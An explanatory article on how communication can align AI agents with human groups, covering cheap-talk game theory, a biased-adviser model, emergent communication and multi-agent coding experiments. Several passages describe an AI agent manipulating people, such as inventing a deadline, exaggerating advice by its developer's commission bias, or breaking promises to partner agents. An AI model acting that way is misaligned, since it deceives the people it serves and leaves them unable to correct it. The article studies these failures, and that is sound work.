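# Communication as a means of aligning AI agents with human groups

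## Agents, groups and what a message can do

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Agents increasingly work with several people at once, in shared calendars, documents and code, and those people do not always want the same thing. Communication is one proposed way to keep an agent useful to all of them. If an agent can state what it intends to do, what it believes and what it thinks people want, they can plan around it and correct its mistakes. The same ability lets it mislead them, or make agreements with other agents at their expense. Research on this draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on experiments with people and with language models.

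Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI agent have one evening to finish a grant application. Three jobs remain: the budget, the narrative and the references. Each job takes all evening, and nobody can see what the others have picked. Game theorists count people as agents too, so this example has three agents. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. Here, everyone's payoff is the number of jobs finished by morning. If each agent picks a job at random, they have a 6 in 27 chance (about 22%) of covering all three. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. There are six ways to assign one agent to each job, and each is an equilibrium. All six have the same payoffs, so the payoffs don't help the agents settle on one, and they may fail to reach any of them.

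If the AI agent sends the message "I'll do the budget" and Ana and Ben believe it, they have two jobs left to split, and their chance of success rises to one half. If Ana then says which job she will do, Ben can take the other. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and sending them doesn't change the payoffs. The chat window, signal or message board that carries them is called a channel.

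Training can also produce coordination. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, designers train several agents together, with rewards that depend on what all of them do. Three AI agents that played through this evening a few thousand times would probably develop a habit about who does the budget. Ana and Ben took no part in the training, so the habit doesn't help them until they hear about it.

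### What a message is worth

The grant evening is a common-interest game, in which all the players want the same outcome and need only coordinate. Suppose instead that the references are tedious and that whoever writes the narrative gets the credit. All three still want the application finished, but each would like somebody else to do the references. That makes it a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict, and a player could now gain by falsely saying "I've already started on the narrative." If Ana and Ben were dividing a fixed sum of money, the game would be zero-sum, because every euro for her would be a euro less for him. Ben would then do best to ignore any message that Ana would like him to act on.

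*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that pure conflict is rare. It hardly exists outside two-player games, because a third player usually gives some pair a reason to team up. Most real situations mix conflict with common interest, and in these the value of a message depends on the payoffs. The paper illustrates this with three standard games. In the table, "cooperate" means hunting the stag in the Stag Hunt and swerving in Chicken.

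| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1 each | −1.2 for the cooperator, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| Chicken | 1 each | 0.5 for the cooperator, 1.5 for the other | 0 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | −0.5 for the cooperator, 1.5 for the other | 0 each |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If a hunter thinks the partner will go for the stag with probability p, going for it too is worth p − 1.2(1 − p), which beats the hare only when p is above about 55%. A message has to raise the partner's confidence above that level. It can do so because a partner who believes "I'm going for the stag" does best to go too, and the speaker then does best to keep to the plan. The speaker also gains nothing by bluffing, since a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does. But if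 a hare hunter did even slightly better when the partner went for the stag, everyone would have a reason to announce "stag" whatever they planned to do, and the announcement would be much weaker evidence of their plans.

Talk helps less in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each can announce that they will drive straight on, and each gains by seeming not to have heard the other. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so even a promise they believe gives them no reason to cooperate. The players could solve the problem by going beyond talk and making a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does.

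Talk works better between real people than these calculations suggest. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, remark that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played three simple games with no information about their opponent, with cheap talk, or after seeing the opponent's previous move. Talk and observation both improved on no information, and which helped more depended on the game.

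### What a message can be about

An agent can announce an intention ("I'll do the budget"), report a belief ("the funder wants the figures in euros"), describe a value ("Ana would rather lose than exaggerate") or make a request ("please leave the references to me"). Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, separates messages about intentions from messages about private information, and notes that most earlier experiments had studied messages about intentions.

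A listener has to check each of the four kinds of message differently. Ben can compare an announced intention with what he finds in the morning. If the agent did something else, it broke a commitment, whatever the reason. He can check a stated belief against the world, though an honest speaker may be wrong. A request is neither true nor false, but it reveals something about what the speaker wants. Claims about values are the hardest to check because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, people may not be sufficiently aware of their own preferences, and they have reasons to misstate them where interests conflict.

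Agents can also share a lot of information but leave out the kind they need. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to build in the same software. When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, the two sets of edits conflicted in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But being able to exchange messages did not raise the share of tasks that succeeded. In one case, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but still failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

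### Coordinating with a group and serving it

Here, a human group is several people whose choices affect one another and whose interests or values may differ. An agent coordinates with the group by fitting its actions to theirs, and is aligned with the group when it acts in ways that serve the members, including when they disagree. An agent can coordinate well without being aligned. The AI agent could divide the work perfectly every evening by always leaving Ben the references. All three could also work together smoothly on an application that Ana would have refused to sign had she known its figures were inflated.

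Dafoe and colleagues draw a related distinction between "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine that works for that person, and "horizontal" coordination, among several parties whose preferences all count. They leave the vertical problem largely to alignment research and take preferences as given. An agent that serves a group faces both problems. It must also be clear whom the agent works for. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that act for one person while talking to someone whose interests may differ, such as a vendor. Candour that would serve the two parties jointly may be disloyal to the person the agent represents.

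Even when an agent serves one person, it is uncertain what the agent should align with. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, and an agent could satisfy one while failing another. When an agent serves several people, it is also uncertain whose view should prevail. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel holds that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live, so building any single moral doctrine into an agent imposes it on those who reject it. Combining everyone's rankings does not fully solve the problem, because impossibility theorems in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, show that any consistent rule for combining them violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

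*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the set of values everyone shares shrinks rapidly as a group grows, and concludes that alignment with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any useful level of detail. That follows if human values have to be preferences that everyone holds. The argument is less damaging to Gabriel's proposal, which requires only a fair way of choosing principles among people who continue to disagree.

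Developers already make such choices, often without presenting them as choices. A standard method of training language models asks people which of two answers they prefer, fits a score to their replies and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that, under idealised conditions, this score ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is its average share of support against the alternatives. Suppose three of five colleagues rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival by three to two, for a score of 60%. Answer B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it wins with a score of 70%. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority winner. With that step, A wins, even though the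 colleagues' rankings are the same.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines serving several users as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, within rules about authority and privacy. The weights are set outside this formula, so it does not settle whose view should prevail. The paper's tests of 26 language models fix the weights and rules in advance, so they measure compliance rather than fairness. Conflict between users still lowered performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when simulated users agreed and 86.8% when they did not. The best model at arranging meetings found a valid time in 80.1% of cases, and larger groups were harder to schedule.

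### Communication as a capability

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is a research agenda that mainly proposes that researchers deliberately build AI's skills at cooperation, as they have built its skill at chess or Go. Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions such as norms and laws. Communication matters because it is often far quicker than inferring the same information from behaviour, as when people compare calendars to find a time when they are both free. The agenda also identifies obstacles to communication.

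Common ground is the background knowledge that speaker and hearer both assume they share. Without it, the hearer can't interpret the message. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that common ground may be hardest to build between humans and machines. People contribute to the difficulty. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

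Limited bandwidth, the amount a channel can carry in a given time, forces a speaker to choose what to leave out. Language models do not seem to choose well. *CollabSim* (2026) found that cooperation between language-model agents generally declined when they had less bandwidth, and that the agents did not reliably reserve it for the most important exchanges. Delay is a separate obstacle. A signal takes between three and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA's engineers send their rover general guidance and let it steer itself.

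The last obstacle is conflicting interests, which give the speaker a reason to deceive and the hearer a reason to stop listening, however well the channel is engineered.

### Five conditions

For talk to align an agent with a group, a chain of things has to go right:

1. The speaker has information that bears on the group's choices.
2. The speaker reports it truthfully.
3. The hearers understand the report.
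4. They believe it, and are right to.
5. What they then do serves the group.

Belief is listed separately because a true and clear message can still achieve nothing if the listener doesn't believe it. Farrell and Rabin point out that a rational listener can always treat cheap talk as meaningless. They add that in practice people start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

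Agents can fail to serve a group even when nobody is lying. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two developers each give a request to their own coding agent. Both requests affect the same code, and neither agent sees the other's request. In the harder tasks the requests conflict, although some solution satisfies both. A task counts as a success if the final code passes both developers' tests, which is a reasonable proxy for serving a group of two. A single agent given both requests (Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic) succeeded on 62% of these harder tasks, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded on 16%. Adding a message channel raised that to 20%, and the best of the four versions the researchers tried reached 32%.

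On the colliding tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the contested code and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But across all the tasks, recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a sound design but still failed because they changed variable names or each left the merging to the other. When the researchers gave each agent its partner's request word for word and told both to solve the two problems together, success rose to 56%. The agents could have sent each other those requests through the existing channel. Some of the gain may come from the instruction, though, since it also changed what each agent was trying to achieve.

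Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs of older models by hand and found a different mix of failures. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% communication itself broke down, for instance because nobody answered a question. They suspect that models trained to distrust claims they cannot verify struggle when they cannot see a partner's work. Both teams picked tasks in which conflict was likely, so their figures show how communication between agents fails but give little indication of how often it fails in ordinary work.

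A good result does not prove that the chain held. The AI agent could invent a deadline to get Ana and Ben into the right jobs, and they would finish the application on time. That would be manipulation, which is influence that bypasses people's judgement instead of informing it. It leaves them unable to correct the agent when its own judgement is wrong. Honest communication can also lead to a bad result, because the agent can tell Ana the truth and she can use it at Ben's expense.

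The next eight cases test different links of this chain. They range from a formal model of costless messages to a hundred agents on one message board. The formal model isolates truthfulness and belief because the speaker knows the facts, nothing obstructs the channel, and the only obstacle is that the two sides' interests differ.

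## How much a costless message can convey when interests differ

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice from a biased adviser. A sender learns a fact and sends one message to a receiver who doesn't know it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, and no rule forbids lying.

Suppose Ana must decide how much money to ask for in the grant application, from nothing to €100,000. The AI agent has studied the funder's past awards and knows the best amount. As far as Ana knows, every amount in the range is equally likely to be the best one. She wants to ask for exactly the best amount. The agent would like her to ask for €5,000 more than that, because its developer earns a commission on grants, and Ana knows this.

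On a scale from 0 to 1, let the best amount be t, Ana's request be a, and the agent's bias be b = 0.05. Ana's payoff is −(a − t)² and the agent's is −(a − t − b)², so both dislike large errors much more than small ones. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a similar case in which the sender leans towards spending more on a public project. In both cases, both sides want a higher figure when the true figure is higher, and this shared interest leaves room for communication.

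### Why the messages become coarse

When the best amount is €40,000, the agent wants Ana to ask for €45,000. If she believed every figure it gave her, it would misreport the best amount as €45,000. If she subtracted €5,000 from every report, it would report €50,000 instead. The agent can offset any fixed discount by adding the same amount to its report.

Talk can still be useful here because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can be meaningful without being precise. Suppose Ana recognises only three messages. She asks for €6,700 if the agent says "small", €30,000 if it says "medium" and €73,300 if it says "large". An agent that knows the best amount is €10,000 would like her to ask for €15,000. Saying "small" makes her request €8,300 too low for the agent, while saying "medium" makes it €15,000 too high. The agent would like to exaggerate a little, but even "medium" exaggerates too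 much, so it truthfully says "small".

For this to work at every amount, the agent must be exactly indifferent at the boundary between two messages. Ana's best response to a message is the midpoint of the interval it covers. Take three neighbouring boundaries x, y and z. At y the agent's ideal request, y + b, has to lie halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals:

y + b = (x + 2y + z) / 4, which rearranges to z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

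So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The N lengths must add up to 1, and from this *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives a first interval of length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. This length must be positive, so N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the boundaries near 0.133 and 0.467, or €13,300 and €46,700. The top message is the vaguest, because "large" has to cover a wide range of figures to keep an agent with a middling figure from sending it. Even two messages require a bias below 0.25, so if the agent wanted at least €25,000 more than Ana did, it could tell her nothing she should believe.

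Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern holds well beyond the uniform example. Under standard assumptions, the sender in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Their original proof contained some incorrect statements, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected without changing the theorem.

Because Ana can't trust a precise figure from the agent, its messages stay vague, and both of them lose. If Ana heard nothing, she would ask for €50,000, and her typical error (the square root of her average squared error) would be about €28,900. Three messages cut that to €12,600. The agent, measured against its own ideal, is typically €13,600 off. If the agent could be honest and believed, Ana would make no error and the agent would be only €5,000 off.

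### When the listener ignores everything

Ana and the agent can use at most three messages, but they may use fewer. In one equilibrium they use two, with a boundary at €40,000. In another, which economists call a babbling equilibrium, Ana ignores the agent and always asks for €50,000. The agent then gains nothing by choosing its words carefully, so they carry no information and Ana is right to ignore them. Sobel notes that cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

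Sometimes the only possible outcome is babbling, in which messages convey no information. A job applicant who wants the better-paid post whatever her ability will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. But where interests overlap, Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd for people who share a language, because the listener would have to ignore a plain statement that the speaker has no motive to falsify.

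Sobel describes a later test, by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, that gives a more formal reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. An equilibrium passes if the sender with the lowest possible figure would not prefer the receiver to know the truth. Suppose the best amount is zero, so the agent's ideal request is €5,000. With two messages, Ana asks for €20,000. The agent would prefer her to know the truth and ask for nothing, so it has a reason to protest that the figure is that low. With three messages, she asks for €6,700, which the agent prefers to her asking for nothing. In games like this one, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes.

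### What learning agents settle on

These arguments concern what rational players ought to do. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning algorithms play the game with no prior information about it. The fact took one of 21 values, spaced 0.05 apart. The sender had 21 messages, none with any initial meaning, and the receiver had 41 possible actions. Each algorithm kept a table of how well each choice had worked in each situation. It usually picked the best choice so far but sometimes experimented, less often over time. They ran the game 1,000 times at each of 51 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, for up to ten million rounds per run.

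They measured how much of the uncertainty about the fact a message removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At the smallest biases, the messages removed nearly all of it. Theory allows that here because the values come in steps, so when b is below 0.025, even the smallest lie overshoots what the sender wants. At the largest biases, the messages conveyed almost nothing, as theory predicts. At biases in between, the learned messages tended to carry more information than the most informative equilibrium allows.

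The algorithms therefore played close to, but not exactly, best responses. The receiver could have gained most at a bias of about 0.2, where a best response would have raised its payoff by roughly 10%. Longer experimentation brought both sides nearer to equilibrium. With ten senders and ten receivers matched at random, all twenty learned the same language.

In one variation, where low values were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse at some biases than if it had ignored every message. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no cogent explanation for this. The equilibrium analysis rules out such an outcome because a rational receiver would never accept it, but a language that emerges from training can let the sender exploit the receiver in this way.

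Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analysed mathematically the case where only the sender learns and the receiver always responds optimally to the sender's current habits. With identical interests, even a sender that started by babbling eventually delivered at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty in their baseline case. The benefit never reached 100% because the receiver, knowing that some messages are random experiments, acts cautiously on all of them, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

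In simulations with a biased sender, no code was stable. The sender used one message for every value above some threshold. Below it, the sender revealed almost everything but kept inflating its reports, so the meanings of the messages kept shifting. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that an informative code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. Each code in these simulations did give way to another, but the messages continued to convey information.

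Language models have already learned a language before they play the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the fact, their bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with the average for the seven models that reliably produced usable messages, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of language models |
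|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the true figure plus their bias. A receiver who has seen enough reports can subtract the bias and recover the truth, and the researchers scored the messages this way. A user who took the number at face value would be wrong by the full amount of the bias.

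The result also doesn't show that the models would pass up a profitable deception, because being vague with this receiver would have lowered their payoff. Some of the models were capable of vagueness. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct one in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did.

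### Announcing what you will do

Neither Ana nor the agent can affect what the best amount is. An announced intention is different because the speaker controls whether it comes true. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for whether to believe one. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they announced.

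When all three colleagues only want the three jobs covered, the agent's message "I'll do the budget" passes both tests. An agent that planned to write the narrative would not want Ana and Ben to expect a budget from it, because then nobody would do the budget. And once Ana and Ben believe the message and take the other two jobs, the agent's best choice is to do the budget.

Robert Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), objected that passing the second test is not enough. Farrell and Rabin present his example as a stag hunt between Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter, with no competition, gets 8. When Artemis says "I'll hunt stag", her message is self-committing, because if she expects Calliope to hunt stag, she gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it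 isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the message. Hunting stag is also risky for Calliope, since it is her better choice only if she is at least 87.5% sure that Artemis will do the same.

Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. Much depends on when Artemis decides what to hunt. If she chose rabbits before speaking and won't reconsider, her announcement is worthless. If she decides after speaking and expects Calliope to believe her, she has no reason to hunt rabbits, because hunting the stag would now give her more. In that case, she would bluff only if she doubted that Calliope would believe her.

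In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the timing makes no difference. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners choose how hard to work. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. The message "I'll work hard" fails both tests, because the speaker wants the partner to believe it whether or not it is true, and does better by slacking even if the partner believes it.

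In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 players who could send a free signal of cooperation before a game of this kind and who copied whoever did well. When any player could meet any other, cooperation failed completely, and letting players occasionally switch strategy at random barely helped. Cooperation could last when each player dealt only with a few fixed neighbours, so the signal alone was not enough to sustain it.

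### What can make words credible

Five things can give a message more weight than cheap talk has: binding commitment, verification, cost, repetition and reputation.

In the grant example, both sides would gain if the agent could commit, before learning the best amount, to reporting it exactly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that AI advisers can't do this at present, because they speak after seeing the information and have no way to commit to a reporting rule that an outsider can verify. Ana could instead commit to letting the agent choose the amount. Her error would then be exactly €5,000, rather than the €12,600 that results from acting on its advice. Delegating works better than taking advice here only because she knows the bias and knows that it is small. If she is wrong about the bias, she will have given up the power to correct the agent.

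Verification means that the speaker can prove a claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, silence also reveals information. Suppose every job applicant wants to look as able as possible and can show a genuine certificate of ability. The most able applicants will show theirs. Employers then assume that anyone who stays silent is below the top, so the next most able show theirs, and so on down. Sobel adds that some facts can be proved in only one direction. For example, a pianist can show that she plays at least this well, but not that she can't play better.

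A costly message can be credible without proof if it costs an honest speaker less than a dishonest one. In the classic case, which Sobel traces to Michael Spence, education signals ability because able people find it easier to acquire. The drawback is waste, because all but the least able get more education than they would if employers could see their ability directly.

When people interact repeatedly, a speaker who breaks a promise can lose future cooperation. Suppose the two partners above agree to work hard until one of them slacks, and to slack from then on. A partner who slacks first gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so each does at least as well by keeping the promise if there is always at least an even chance of another round. Talk can then help by letting one partner propose the arrangement. But the people it helps may not be the ones whose interests matter. Farrell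 and Rabin describe a firm suggesting to a competitor that both cut output, which would raise their profits at their customers' expense. They note that experiments support treating such talk with suspicion, as competition law does.

Reputation extends the penalty for breaking a promise to the speaker's dealings with other people. This works only if someone notices the broken promise and tells others, and if the speaker keeps the same identity, because an agent that can return under a new name loses little by breaking its promises.

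### Speakers who dislike lying, and listeners who disagree

The basic model assumes that speakers lie whenever they benefit from it. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021), in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested this with 200 people, who met a new partner in each of 15 rounds. Some players in each round gained from cooperating if their partner did too, while others always earned more by not cooperating. Nobody knew which kind their partner was. Depending on the session, players could send a promise to cooperate for free, could send one for a fee of 3 points, or could not send messages.

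Would-be cooperators averaged 21.7 points without messages, 26.8 when promises carried a fee and 30.8 when promises were free. The last figure is slightly above 30, the theoretical ceiling for free talk. In theory, free promises should not raise the best result would-be cooperators can reach, because the other players would make the same promise, whereas a fee should help by making promises more selective. The fee did make them more selective, but it also put off about half of the would-be cooperators. Free promises carried real information because about half of the players with a reason to bluff didn't. It would be risky to assume the same reluctance to bluff in an AI agent, whose behaviour depends on how its developers trained it.

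The model also has a single listener. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.05 relative to Ana and 0.3 relative to Ben. Speaking to each privately, it could tell Ana which of three ranges the truth lies in, but it could tell Ben nothing he should believe. If both hear the same message and act on it, what they should believe depends on how much the agent cares about each of their responses, which the two-player game does not include.

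Groups also contain several speakers, which can help. Sobel notes that if two senders know the same fact and their biases are small, honest reports from both can be an equilibrium, because the receiver can respond to contradictory reports in a way that neither sender likes. This fails if the senders coordinate their reports. Kawamura studies a decision-maker who consults many people about a public good, and finds that yes-or-no messages work well when exaggeration is the main problem.

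A more basic assumption is that the listener knows the speaker's bias. Ana could work out how much to believe only because she knew about the commission. Someone using an AI agent often doesn't know which way it is biased, or whether it is biased at all. Condorelli and Furlan leave open whether a person learning to communicate with one of their algorithms would arrive at a common language with it, and which of the two would manipulate the other.

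## Agents that learn their own signals, and whether people can use them

Condorelli and Furlan's algorithms developed a language for a game with one fact and one message. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to develop their own signals, which they call emergent communication, in harder tasks where several agents see different things and act over many steps. The designers supply a channel and symbols with no assigned meanings, and the agents learn to use the symbols in ways that earn reward.

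### How training produces a code

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained agents to solve a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can leave the switch on or off, and can announce that everyone has now visited the room. A true announcement frees all the prisoners (a reward of 1) and a false one kills them all (−1). The switch is the prisoners' only means of communication, and it carries one bit. The researchers tested games with three prisoners over six days and four prisoners over ten. Even perfect players can't always win, because in about a quarter of the six-day games someone never visits the room.

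Learning to communicate is hardest at the start. A message brings no reward unless the receiver already responds to it correctly, and the receiver has no reason to respond until the message means something. The agents must also search an enormous space of possible policies, which contains 4^88,572 for a single agent in the four-prisoner game.

The researchers compared two training methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning, a message is treated as another action. The agent estimates how much reward tends to follow each setting of the switch and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. In differentiable inter-agent learning, the switch can take any numerical value during training, and the sender's network passes this number directly to the receiver's. When the receiver makes an error, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in the number would have reduced the error, and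 adjusts the sender accordingly. This direction of improvement is called a gradient. Random noise in the channel pushes the numbers into two clusters, so after training a cut-off can turn them back into "on" and "off".

With three prisoners, agents trained with either method found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games, whether they shared one network or had one each. With four, agents that used gradients and shared a network did best. Agents that had separate networks and treated messages as actions did no better than agents without a switch. The gap between the methods was larger in two games about recognising handwritten digits, where only agents trained with gradients learned good codes. In a simplified version of one of these games, the average reward for every message is zero until the receiver understands it, so a sender that learns only from reward learns nothing. The gradient also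 depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the sender can still learn from it.

The researchers then decoded the three-prisoner strategy from a sample of 1,000 games. "On" meant that one prisoner had visited and "off" meant that two had, so a newcomer who found the switch off was the third visitor and made the announcement. The opposite code would have worked equally well, so a person replacing one of the agents would need someone to tell them which code the agents used. Gradient training could not teach the person the code, because the method needs access to the inside of both networks.

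### Whether the messages do anything

If agents score better with a channel than without one, they are probably using it. Researchers also look for patterns in the messages, but these can mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends statistically on what the sender saw or is about to do, from positive listening, where the message changes what the hearer does.

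One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, or how much an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its own next action. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. The tester keeps the situation fixed, replaces the message with each alternative, and records how much the hearer's action probabilities change.

They applied both measures to pairs of agents that exchanged free messages and then each chose a move. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. When each agent had two moves to choose from, speaker consistency was about 0.20, well above the level for random messages, and one agent appeared to announce its moves clearly. But changing the message barely affected the other agent's move in 89% of test games, and in 99.9% when each agent had eight moves to choose from.

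The researchers then trained new pairs while replacing every message with a random one before delivery. Speaker consistency was still about 0.20, although the agents' own messages could not have affected anything. The pattern arose because one network produced both the action and the message, so features it had developed for choosing actions also shaped its messages. When each agent had separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. The hearers lost little by ignoring the messages, because the payoffs they could already see predicted the other agent's move almost as well.

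Cutting the channel after training is also an unreliable test, because neural networks often perform badly on unfamiliar inputs. The score may fall even if the messages never carried any information.

### When the agents want different things

The prisoners all want the same outcome, but *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained pairs of agents whose interests could conflict. They had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree before a randomly chosen deadline. In some runs, they exchanged formal proposals, which bound the sender if the other accepted. In others, they exchanged strings of arbitrary symbols that did not bind the sender (cheap talk), and had to accept or refuse proposed divisions without seeing them.

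Selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own share, learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals. With symbols alone, they mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took everything. They achieved 75% of the best possible joint value, compared with 77% with no channel. Agents that each received the sum of both rewards achieved 99% with symbols and 95% without. In these pairs, one agent reported its values and the other worked out the division. A program trained to read the messages recovered the reporting agent's values 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

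Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, messages become coarser before they become useless as interests diverge, but Cao and colleagues took it to predict no communication once interests differ by a finite amount. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) tested partial conflict in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. In their game, the sender knows a point on a circle, and the receiver picks a point after hearing a message. Each wants the pick to land on its own target, and the angle between the two targets sets the degree of conflict, from 0° (identical interests) to 180° (directly opposed interests). Standard learning methods produced communication under partial conflict, and more of it when interests were closer.

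The researchers also revisited Cao's negotiation game. They found that communication emerges in it only if both agents benefit, and that selfish agents learned to communicate after a slight change to the game.

An agent that cares about the other side's reward can also lose out to a selfish one. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a community of ten agents, one of which cared about joint reward. When paired with that one, the selfish agent obtained 81% of the value available to it through proposals. Name tags that let it recognise its partners raised this to 96%.

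### Rewarding influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents directly for affecting one another. An agent receives a bonus when another agent would probably have acted differently had the first one done something else. To estimate this, the algorithm compares the other agent's action probabilities with their average across the actions the first agent could have taken. Lowe and colleagues report that agents with this bonus performed better in several settings.

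The bonus also rewards manipulation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that it counts an effect on others whether or not anyone benefits. If the AI agent tells Ana that the funder's deadline is eight o'clock, and she stops her other work to finish the budget, the agent earns the same bonus whether the deadline is real or invented.

Listeners that learn from their own results have some protection against exploitation. They eventually stop responding to messages that lower their reward, so the sender loses its influence. But this takes time and clear feedback. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the sender sometimes still exploited the receiver after millions of rounds, and a person may deal with an agent only a few times.

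The causal test for listening can't detect manipulation either, because it shows whether a message changed an action, not who gained. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore compare each side's results with what it would get without messages. They count the exchange as communication if both sides do better, and as manipulation if one gains at the other's expense. This misses manipulation that leaves everyone better off, as a made-up deadline might.

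### Private conventions in Hanabi

None of these experiments had people as listeners. Much of the research on whether people can work with trained agents uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack in each colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The third wrongly played card ends the game.

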